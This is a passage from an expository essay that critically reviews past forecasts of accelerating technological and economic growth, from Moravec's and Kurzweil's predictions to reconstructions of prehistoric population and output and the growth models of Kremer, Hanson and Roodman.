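| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, in about ten years with an Apollo-scale effort |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, in about 20 years with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer, by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

The requirement rose a hundredfold and the predicted date moved decades later, partly because the early estimates assumed funding that never came. The final hardware forecast was fairly accurate. In 2020 Nvidia launched a $699 graphics card that could do roughly 100 trillion low-precision operations a second, though only in the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. There was still no robot with a person's all-round abilities.

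Moravec thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, because no one would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one human being when millions of people were available. He was wrong, and technology companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI. Yet the same paper explains why this can make sense. A big computer at the factory could do the learning once, and customers would get fully educated copies.

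In an exchange about whose computer was supposed to matter, Hanson questioned the link between cheap hardware and progress (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). If it was the typical researcher's, he pointed out, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing all the rest. The leading AI companies later did give supercomputers to a few people. The total amount of computing in a few projects grew much faster than its price fell, so a chart of what $1,000 buys was a poor guide to when abilities would appear.

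### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the widest claims. His law of accelerating returns starts from the fact that each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid improvement and a plateau. Before one technology levels off, a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits from separate transistors. Kurzweil called this a "cascade of S-curves" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Fisher and Severini explain in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that he expected the series as a whole to grow exponentially even though each curve flattens out.

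A chain of S-curves can have almost any shape. Suppose each technology improves performance a thousandfold before the next one replaces it. If each lasts 20 years, growth is exponential. If each lasts half as long as the one before, the durations are 20, 10, 5 years and so on, and performance reaches infinity within 40 years. If each lasts longer than the one before, growth slows. The shape depends on how quickly the replacements come, which can only be determined from data. When Kurzweil wrote, there was good evidence that growth in computing was accelerating. On Moravec's chart, the doubling time shrinks from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, across several different technologies. Kurzweil extended the law from computing to technology in general, to biological evolution and eventually to the whole universe.

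Kurzweil also quantified the general law. He told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. The total is about 20,000 only if each decade's final rate applies throughout that decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. Neither figure can be tested, because nobody has defined a year of progress.

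Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045 using a separate estimate that, by then, the machine intelligence created each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He had already predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), whereas Good and Moravec moved theirs later. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose start and end people may dispute.

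### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", applies the idea to the whole of history. Each point is a milestone, such as the first multicellular life or the invention of farming. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how long passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. For one version, Kurzweil used a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster. The list has 27 milestones, from the first stars 10 billion years ago to the internet and the human genome, which Modis dated to 1995.

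Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did the mathematics that Kurzweil had left out. He divided one year by each interval to get a rate of milestones per year, y, and found that the list fits

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This accounts for 99.9% of the variation. It is a hyperbola, although Kurzweil called the pattern exponential. Korotayev then analyzed a list of 20 turning points that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without knowing of Modis's work and without using any of the same sources. The curve was almost the same, with infinity in 2027.

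The obvious objection is that people know more about recent events and find them more important. If a historian lists milestones so that each is about twice as old as the next, the intervals shrink in proportion to age, and the list produces a hyperbola that becomes infinite near the date of writing, whatever actually happened. Modis's milestones are on average 2.3 times as old as their successors. He grouped the Cambrian explosion, the first trees, the first insects and the first reptiles into one entry, but gave steam engines, automobiles and transistors separate entries. The excellent fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the interval after a milestone can't be longer than the time from that milestone to the present. When the ages range from five years to 10 billion, this limit alone makes old intervals long and recent ones short.

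Korotayev shared some of these doubts. He had many complaints about how Modis and Panov had selected, described and dated their events, and he took the charts seriously only when the two independent lists gave nearly the same equation. That agreement makes it unlikely that either man adjusted his list to get the curve. They could still have shared a habit in choosing events, since each was writing around 2000 and looking for the turning points that led to his own time. The date is also not very stable, since Panov's own calculation from his list had put the singularity in 2004.

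The formula can't easily be tested against later events, because the chart has no rule for deciding what counts as a milestone. Starting from the internet in 1995, the formula implies further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and infinitely many more before 2029. A supporter could count the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012 and the language model GPT-3 in 2020 as the first two, but a skeptic could reply that neither belongs on a list with the origin of life.

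Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his own milestones, arguing that curves of this kind are the lower halves of S-curves and that the pace of change peaked around 2000 and will now decline. He is right that growth in any real quantity must eventually slow. But the early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so small errors in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Modis himself underestimated the ceiling for internet use when he fitted an S-curve that leveled off near 72%, which use has since exceeded.

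Korotayev also expects a slowdown, but he reads the end of the hyperbola as an inflection point, around which acceleration gives way to deceleration. His main evidence is world population, which began to leave von Foerster's very similar curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the curve reaches infinity. He thinks technological change began to decelerate at about the same time. He supports this with calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one turning point and the next, while the intervals shrank by about the same factor. One would expect this if more people meant more inventors.

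This gives a reason for the slowdown as well as a curve, although Fomin's factors depend on someone's choice of turning points. It is a weaker argument against Good, Solomonoff and Kurzweil, who expected machines to do the inventing. If machines can invent, the number of inventors may grow rapidly even if the human population doesn't.

### Which claims held up

Hardware forecasts did best when they extended a measured trend and stated a quantity and a price. Even then, the predicted date for a computer to match the human brain depended on the estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2019. He estimated that this would require 20 quadrillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and $1,000 computers in 2019 fell far short of that.

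Early forecasts of machine abilities were decades too optimistic. According to Open Philanthropy, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in a 1950s talk that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. The forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s look much better now that AI does expert-level work in mathematics and programming, but the deadlines Vinge and Kurzweil set have not yet arrived.

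Forecasts of how people would live did worst. In 2020 a volunteer project divided Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 people judged them. Slashdot reports that they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. One failed prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes an earlier round, with nine volunteers and 172 statements, in which his predictions for 2009 did considerably better. Some of the failed predictions may still come true later, and the ratings also depend on wording. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that a vague prediction looks basically true to a charitable judge and less so to a stricter one. Even so, the drop between 2009 and 2019 suggests that Kurzweil was much better at predicting which existing products would spread than when new ones would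 arrive.

The volunteers worked through long lists of predictions from one book, but most discussions of these forecasts rely on the few that people remember, which distorts the count. Fisher and Severini credit Henry Adams with a prediction for "by or before the year 2025", but 2025 came from one of his variants, and his main calculation gave 1921. Good's 1964 essay is famous, but few people quote his 1959 guess, which had already begun to look too early. If a hundred people each picked a random year between 1980 and 2080 for the arrival of human-level AI, about ten would pick the right decade by chance and later seem prescient.

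Skeptics are selective too, and tend to remember the forecasts that failed. Vinge repeated a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years, and gave calendar dates so that nobody could say the same of him. Once AI manages a task, people forget the forecasts that it never would. Nobody has a complete list of past predictions, so a success rate based on famous forecasts, high or low, is a poor guide to how far to trust the next one.

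## Estimates of population and output before 1800

Korotayev's milestone curves depend on which events someone thought important. Long-run series of population and output are reconstructions for most of the world before 1800, though they look more solid than the milestone curves because they consist of numbers. No country held a modern census before the late eighteenth century, and nobody measured world output until much later. Many of the reconstructed figures derive from a single atlas.

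### The atlas behind the charts

Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, published the *Atlas of World Population History* with Richard Jones in 1978. It gives each country's population every century or half-century, in some cases starting in 400 BC. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) reconstructed their methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. Where they had an early census, they worked backwards from it. Elsewhere they guessed how many people a given kind of economy could support, gave similar places the same growth rate, or assumed steady growth until the late Middle Ages. For Burma, the oldest evidence they mention is a count of houses in 1783, but their figures start more than two thousand years earlier. In about a third of countries, they had the population double between AD 1 and 1000. They were open about these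 methods and admitted that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky."

The atlas's figures for England can be checked against a reconstruction that other historians made from records of births and deaths. Between 1650 and 1700, England's population grew by 0.26% a year according to the atlas, but shrank by 0.07% a year according to the reconstruction. If the atlas is wrong about the direction of change in a well-documented country three centuries ago, there is little reason to trust its figures for the ancient world.

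The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned these figures into a series that many later writers have used. He took the figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from the atlas, earlier ones from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, and most later ones from the United Nations. The series starts with 125,000 early humans a million years ago and reaches 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500.

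Kremer wrote that the atlas's figures after 200 BC rest mainly on historical sources, such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones on archaeology and anthropology. But when the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) tried to trace Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he found that, as far as he could tell, they all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades before. The figures appear to follow a rule of thumb of roughly one doubling per millennium, with 7 million people in 4000 BC, 14 million in 3000, 27 million in 2000 and 50 million in 1000. Newberry (2023) reports in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for dates before 10,000 BC partly on the density of present-day gorilla populations.

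### Estimates that copy one another

Most of the series behind charts such as Our World in Data's *World population, comparison of different historical sources* (2023) overlap heavily, though they look like independent estimates. The economist Angus Maddison, whose figures for income and population are the standard source for many countries, relied extensively on the atlas for the years before 1500. By Guinnane's count, he changed 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Some of the changes were large, such as his doubling of the estimate for Peru in the year 1000.

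The main alternatives to the atlas aren't much better. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben wrote that he had neither the means nor the time to go through the existing documentation, so he drew a curve through other people's figures and extended it into the past. John Durand graded Colin Clark's estimates from A to D and gave most of them a D, meaning they rested on assumed growth rates. Even the agreement about the period after 1650 owes a lot to one statistician, Walter Willcox. According to *Historical Population Estimates* (Caldwell and Schindlmayr 2002), Willcox was particularly keen to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, as evidence of the worldwide effect of European expansion.

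McEvedy and Jones tried to keep their world population totals consistent with earlier estimates, which is largely why they agree. The economist Bradford DeLong remarked in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) that the published series aren't correct just because they are close to one another.

Many researchers now use Utrecht University's History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which covers population and land use since 10,000 BC. The blog post *History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE)* (2011) lists the atlas as a main source of national populations for version 3.1, along with a book by Massimo Livi-Bacci, who took his early figures from Biraben. Newberry compared version 3.2 with the atlas and found them essentially identical, apart from better modern data and some local estimates that he couldn't trace. He also quotes error margins from HYDE's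 makers, who based them partly on their own judgment: 10% in 1800, 25% in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 95% in 10,000 BC. They also give a more cautious set of margins twice as wide, but for AD 1 that means 150%, a range that includes negative populations.

Version 3.5 of HYDE, which Klein Goldewijk (2025) released as *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, replaced version 3.4 in June 2025. According to the Copernicus Land Change Lab's *HYDE project* page, the new version uses radiocarbon dates for the start of farming in Eurasia. These dates should improve its maps of early farmland, but they don't show how many people lived in a region.

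### Turning people into output

DeLong estimated world output by multiplying Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person. For 1820 onward, he used Maddison's income figures. Between 1820 and the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher, and each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times, when a little more food would have let more children survive, and used it to estimate income from population growth. His estimates were $344 per person in 10,000 BC, $404 in AD 1, $331 in 1300 and $512 in 1500.

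DeLong calculated these ups and downs in estimated income from the population series, so they provide no new evidence about wages or harvests. They also slightly exaggerate any acceleration in population, because faster population growth automatically raises estimated income. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, DeLong's estimate of world output grows 158-fold, while population grows 106-fold.

Maddison preferred to assume that income stayed flat before 1500, close to subsistence, which he usually put at about $400 a person. Under this assumption, world output grows at the same rate as population. With either method, estimates of world output before 1500 mostly reflect estimates of population.

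The treatment of new goods matters more for recent centuries. DeLong guessed that about three-quarters of present-day spending is on things that didn't exist in 1800, so in his preferred series he multiplied income growth since then by four, an adjustment he called somewhat arbitrary. World output grew 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with this adjustment and 59-fold without it. AI Impacts used the unadjusted version, which Newberry also preferred.

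In his February lecture notes, *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, DeLong (2026) called his latest long-run figures guesses that are "not just empirically but conceptually shaky". The notes also estimate that technology grew less than 3% a century before the year 800 and 8% a century from 800 to 1600. He calculates those rates by adding half the growth rate of population to the growth rate of income per person. Since income per person hardly grew in the farming era, his early figures for technology are largely population estimates too.

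### A different figure for AD 1

Arguments about whether growth was already accelerating before industrialization depend heavily on the figures for AD 1. Kremer calculated that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% from then to 1600. If the second period ends in 1500, before the faster growth of the sixteenth century, its rate is 0.061%.

But the atlas's 170 million is the lowest estimate for AD 1 that the US Census Bureau lists. The others run from 200 million to 400 million, and Biraben's 255 million is 1.5 times the atlas's figure. Changing only the AD 1 figure, while keeping the atlas's 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500, shows how much the choice of estimate affects the average growth rates. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later population to the earlier one, divided by the number of years between them.

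| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 | Second period against first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (170 ÷ 1.5) | 0.033% | 0.088% | 2.6 times as fast |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 times as fast |
| 255 million (170 × 1.5) | 0.042% | 0.034% | 18% slower |

Raising the AD 1 population estimate by half makes growth slow down after that date instead of speeding up. The earlier growth rate changes little, because the increase is spread over 10,000 years, but the later rate nearly halves. The two rates are equal if the population in AD 1 was 231 million, and most of the other estimates in the Bureau's list are higher. If Biraben's figure of 460 million is also used for 1500, growth is nearly constant, at 0.042% a year before AD 1 and 0.039% after.

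Kremer recognized that the people who made the estimates might have had a theory in mind, but he thought this would bias the estimates against his own theory. If they had filled gaps by assuming constant growth, they would have hidden any acceleration. For AD 1, the bias probably favored his theory. McEvedy and Jones defended their low figure by arguing that it fit better on the exponential curve "that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". As the table shows, a low figure for AD 1 makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it.

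The result also depends on the choice of periods. With 255 million people in AD 1 and an end date of 1700, growth is again faster in the second period, at 0.051% a year. In Kremer's own series, however, population grew by 0.12% a year in the last millennium BC and by only 0.04% in the first millennium AD, a slowdown of almost two-thirds.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figure for AD 1 could plausibly be off by a factor of two or more, enough to make any inference from it unreliable. But he rightly pointed out that discarding the figure doesn't establish constant growth, since doing so also weakens some of the evidence against acceleration.

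### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists also estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates, which are independent of the atlas. Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date a seed, a bone or the charcoal from a hearth. More people leave more of these remains, so researchers collect thousands of dates from a region and use the number from each period as a proxy for population. Each measurement gives a range of possible years, so they add up the probabilities from all the samples for each year to get a curve. The curve shows only relative population size, but that is enough to calculate a growth rate.

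Older material is more likely to have eroded, which makes early populations look too small. Researchers usually correct for this with a formula that implies a deposit from 6,000 years ago is about 2.4 times as likely to survive as one from 13,000 years ago. Without the correction, a population that grew by 0.041% a year between those dates would appear to have grown by about 0.053% a year.

Excavation is uneven too, and one famous site can yield more dates than a whole district. *Late Glacial and Early Holocene human demographic responses* (2020), a study of Atlantic Iberia, corrected for this by keeping one randomly chosen date for each 30-year phase of a site, which left 284 of its 371 dates. Converting radiocarbon years to calendar years can also bunch dates together and create a false population boom.

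Changes in people's habits are harder to correct for. A village with permanent houses and grain stores probably leaves more datable rubbish per person than a camp does, so a switch to farming could raise the count without any change in population. Archaeologists' dating practices also vary. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023), a study of the central Mediterranean, warns that its curve is harder to interpret after about 700 BC, because archaeologists date later sites less systematically by radiocarbon.

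For these reasons, Christiano doubted that radiocarbon data can track growth while people are changing how they live and what they make, as they did when farming began. Garfinkel had more confidence in the method, but still gave it about a one-in-three chance of being almost useless for distinguishing smooth acceleration from sudden jumps.

### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

The best-known challenge to the idea that farming sped up growth comes from Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*. They used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging, and found that population grew by an average of 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. Comparing this with earlier radiocarbon studies, they found about the same rate in Australia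 and in Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm. They concluded that the global climate or human biology set the long-run growth rate, rather than the way people got their food.

The match is striking, but it depends partly on the choice of period. The curve for Wyoming and Colorado levels off and then falls after 6,000 years ago, and Zahid and his colleagues leave those years out of the growth rate. In defense, they note that a count for all of North America shows no such decline. The measured period also starts fairly soon after people first reached the Americas, so some of the growth may have come from settling empty land. They present HYDE's estimates of world population, which also give about 0.04%, as an independent check. Those estimates don't rely on radiocarbon, but they come largely from the atlas, so their agreement adds little.

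Foragers and farmers could also share a long-run average growth rate of 0.04% even if one group grew steadily and the other repeatedly boomed and crashed. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, point out that growth rates from archaeology are orders of magnitude lower than those anthropologists observe among recent foragers. They argue that archaeological records are too coarse to show how these populations rose and fell. Even in Wyoming and Colorado, growth or decline over a century was often more than ten times as fast as the long-run average.

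### More births after farming

Skeletons give stronger evidence that farming affected population growth. A population with more births has more young people, so a larger share of those who die are young. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) examined the proportion of immature skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries and found that fertility rose for a long time after farming began to reach Europe about 9,000 years ago. Radiocarbon counts also showed faster growth, and the two kinds of evidence were significantly correlated.

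However, cemeteries don't show how fast the population grew, because they give no measure of the death rate. Earlier research put the rise in fertility at about two extra births per woman. Zahid and colleagues calculated that, with the death rates of modern foragers, women need to have 4.11 children on average for a population to grow by 0.04% a year. At 4.15 children, growth doubles to 0.08%. By the same method, two extra children with no change in death rates would mean growth of about 1.6% a year, which would multiply a population millions of times over in a thousand years. Deaths must therefore have risen almost as much as births, and any burst of growth must have been short, so the long-run growth rate could have barely changed even though women were having more children.

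Researchers can use the variety of mutations in living people to estimate when a population expanded, but their results conflict. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, whom Newberry cites, found that populations grew five times as fast after the invention of agriculture as during earlier hunter-gatherer expansions. Other genetic studies put the main expansion before farming. Newberry considers the method too unreliable to settle questions on this scale.

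Several regional studies show bursts of growth. When cereal farming reached Britain and Ireland around 4000 BC, the number of radiocarbon dates rose by more than 1% a year, enough to more than quadruple it in 150 years. Births alone are unlikely to explain that rise, so migrants from the mainland probably contributed. In the central Mediterranean study, which uses 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites, population starts to grow around 6150 BC, peaks about 600 years later and then declines for a thousand years. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) reports that growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed markedly about a century after the first signs of rice farming. According to the paper, its growth rates cover a short period and aren't comparable with long-run averages from elsewhere. Population growth could also have led to farming. *Population growth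 as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016) treats it as a reason why people there began to domesticate plants.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. A 2025 model from the University of Bath, which Earth.com describes in *The birth of farming was driven by people, not the planet*, treats foragers and farmers somewhat like prey and predators. It has six parameters, including growth rates, migration, deaths from conflict and how quickly foragers took up farming. The researchers fitted it to population curves from radiocarbon dates, so it depends on the accuracy of those curves.

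*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, November 2025) reported that world population growth became about 4.5 times as fast after roughly 5500 BC. Its 206 data points come from smoothing scattered published estimates, so the large number of points doesn't mean there is much evidence behind them. Kremer's series has a similar bend around 5000 BC, in the part that Garfinkel traced to one paragraph.

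### A jump in level

World population growth sped up at some point in prehistory. Zahid and colleagues worked backwards from the roughly one billion people alive in 1800, assuming growth of 0.04% a year, and got a population of only a few individuals about 50,000 years ago. The real population was larger, so it must have grown more slowly on average before farming, or shrunk for long periods. DeLong's current guesses are 10,000 people 75,000 years ago and 5 million 10,000 years ago, which imply growth of just under 0.01% a year. The climate became warmer and more stable at about the time farming began, and the evidence can't separate their effects on population growth.

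The regional evidence fits a one-time jump in population density better than a lasting jump in the growth rate. Newberry gives typical densities of 0.1 people per square kilometer for foragers and 0.6 for farmers, though the figure for foragers is very uncertain. A region that took up farming could fill up quickly and then return to slow growth. If a sixfold increase spread around the world over 5,000 years, it would add about 0.036 percentage points to the annual growth rate of world population, nearly as much as the long-run rate itself. The world total would then look as if it had entered a faster growth mode, even though no region's growth rate had risen permanently.

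## Statistical fits to the whole record of growth

Several researchers have fitted equations to the whole record at once instead of comparing regions or periods. They used much the same data, most of it from the atlas, but got very different forecasts: an economy that doubles every two weeks, infinite output around 2047, and a world population that starts to shrink in 2030.

### Kremer's regression

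Kremer tested directly for acceleration by calculating the average growth rate over each interval in his population series and estimating how strongly it rose with the population at the start of the interval. This strength is B in the equation g = s·y^B, with y as population instead of output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives Kremer's estimate for the data up to 1960 as 1.22, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance alone) of 0.112. The estimate is almost eleven standard errors above zero, which seems to rule out constant growth.

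In the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel objected that a single change in the growth rate would give much the same result. If there had been no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, a regression would also put B well above zero. He therefore ran a similar regression on population since 10,000 BC and stopped it before industrialization. With data up to 1700, B was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes constant growth and excludes Kremer's value. B did not rise clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was clearly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of one figure, for growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Garfinkel puts little weight on any of these results because he thinks the early data are close to guesses.

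Roodman replied that Garfinkel had gone too far. A smooth curve fitted to a record with one big step would produce long runs of errors in the same direction, and Kremer had checked whether his errors looked random. Roodman instead faulted Kremer for treating the error in each interval as if it had no effect on later growth. If growth depends on population, a plague also slows the growth that follows it. Applying Kremer's equation to two successive five-year intervals also gives a different result from applying it once to ten years.

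### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modeled world output as a few exponential curves that overtake one another, rather than fitting one law. The figures here come from his May 2000 revision, which he replaced that October. He began with DeLong's preferred output series, which adds growth since 1800 to allow for new goods. He replaced the oldest population figures with estimates starting in two million BC, which gave him 54 data points.

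His simplest model adds the curves together. Imagine a large, slow economy with a small, fast one inside it. The total grows slowly until the small economy catches up, and then it grows fast. To let this switch be more or less abrupt, Hanson combined the curves with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one and C is total output. The growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. If a is very large, the bigger mode gets nearly all the weight, so growth jumps as soon as the new mode overtakes the old. If a is close to zero, the weights stay nearly equal even when one mode is thousands of times as big as the other, and the switch takes a very long time. Hanson fitted three modes and let each transition have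 its own a:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Growth it added | a at its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 580-fold | 0.094 |

With these values, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or less than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or nearly 70 of its doubling times. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, whereas industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

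In the version Hanson preferred, the world is still in the middle of a slow transition and growth should rise throughout this century, although people often picture his modes as flat steps. Growth should have been about 5% a year in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020, and it should reach 7.7% by 2100. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year, or 4.4% with DeLong's allowance for new goods. A long spell of unexpectedly slow growth is therefore a problem for this model too.

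Hanson reported an average error of 1.7% for the three-mode model and 1.8% for a plain sum of four curves. The best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. These percentages look too small to be errors in output itself. In Kremer's figures, population more than tripled in the last millennium BC, while Hanson's farming curve only slightly more than doubles in a thousand years. The percentages probably refer to the logarithm of output, which Hanson used for the fitting. If so, the typical error in output is much larger.

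The comparison also favors the three-mode model because it has more adjustable constants. Each exponential needs a starting size and a growth rate, and each transition needs a value for *a*, which makes eight constants, while a hyperbola has at most three. The extra constants alone would account for some of the improvement, and Hanson did not correct for this.

Roodman's more basic objection was that the formula, taken literally, has every later revolution already under way two million years ago, but too small to notice. In the four-curve version, industry doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest mode in 1903. Halving its output every 15 years back to AD 1 takes about 127 halvings and leaves far less than a trillionth of a cent. Hanson suggested a more believable story, in which a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, but his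 formula includes no such threshold.

### A next mode measured in weeks

Hanson then asked what would follow if the pattern continued. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He took a third ratio from animal evolution. The largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years, and hunting grew about 150 times as fast. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these ratios, output will double every 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively. At 2.3 weeks, the slowest of these rates, the economy would grow about seven-millionfold in a year.

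The transition Hanson drew would come with little warning. In 2040, growth is less than 0.4% higher than before. The change first becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is 6% higher, as if it had gone from 5% to 5.3%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

Hanson called the estimate of the next doubling time remarkably precise, but it rests on three ratios, one of which is unrelated to output. It also depends on how he joined the curves. His four-curve model fits almost as well and adds a mode with a doubling time of 58 years. With that mode, some past speed-ups are much smaller, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from less than three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which first announced the work to a mailing list, gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of another version of the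 paper, he wrote of "days, not years".

The timing is even less certain. If industry adds as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper. Counting the doublings of the industrial mode itself while it is the largest gives 2067 and 2075. Comparisons with brain evolution give 2072 by the first method and 2120 by the second.

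Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900 to see how such forecasts might have done in the past. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and in DeLong's adjusted series it grew 37-fold. The three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020, but its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was nearly the same as before. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than those of growth rates. The test is useful, but it somewhat favors the models, since he already knew how the twentieth century had gone when he chose the number of curves and the formula.

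### Roodman's random histories

Roodman went back to a single law and added chance. In his model, output changes over any short period for three reasons. Reinvestment adds an amount proportional to y^(1+B), as in the equation for hyperbolic growth. Decay removes a fixed percentage, because people forget skills and things wear out. A random shock then pushes output up or down, and larger economies have larger shocks. In symbols,

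dy = (s·y^(1+B) + δ·y)·dt + σ·√(y·y^(1+B))·dW

where δ is negative if there is decay, σ sets the size of the shocks and dW is the random part.

The model is easier to picture with x = 1/y^B in place of output, y. Without decay or shocks, x falls by the same amount every year, and output becomes infinite when x reaches zero. Shocks make x wander on its way down. Each simulated history is one such path, and an early shock, good or bad, can change it for thousands of years. The method also handles unevenly spaced data, which matters because the first two points in the series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. In simulations where Roodman knew the true value of B, estimates made with Kremer's method varied almost three times as widely as his own.

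He chose the square-root term because it gives an equation with an exact solution, one that economists already used to model interest rates. He acknowledged that this choice may misstate how random history has been.

Roodman fitted the model to his own series for world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, which combines the atlas's population figures with Maddison's incomes. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the simulated futures that start from output in 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047. In a plain-language post for Open Philanthropy, he gave that date a margin of error of plus or minus 16 years. The margin reflects only how precisely the data determine the median date, assuming the equation is right. His estimate that the chance of output never becoming infinite is one in 10^69 rests on the same assumption.

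Other choices of data give similar dates:

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BC, ten-year steps after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BC, ten-year steps after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with old figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with old figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |

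For the last two rows, Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds or nearly tripled them, and made smaller changes to later ones. This is a severe test for errors that make all the old figures too high or too low together, but it does not test for an error in a single figure, such as the population in AD 1.

The starting date of the data affects the model's account of the past much more than its forecast of the future. When Roodman fitted the whole series from 1 million BC, with yearly data after 1950, the model implied a 98% chance that humanity would dwindle without ever taking off. With data from 10,000 BC, that chance was close to zero. He preferred the later start, partly because the older numbers are so conjectural and partly because language had changed how ideas spread.

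Even with the later start, chance has a large effect on timing. Of twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BC, one had infinite output by 3000 BC, and others had not taken off by AD 5000. The median date was 1527. If the model is right, long-run acceleration made an industrial revolution likely at some point, but it doesn't explain why one came in the eighteenth century.

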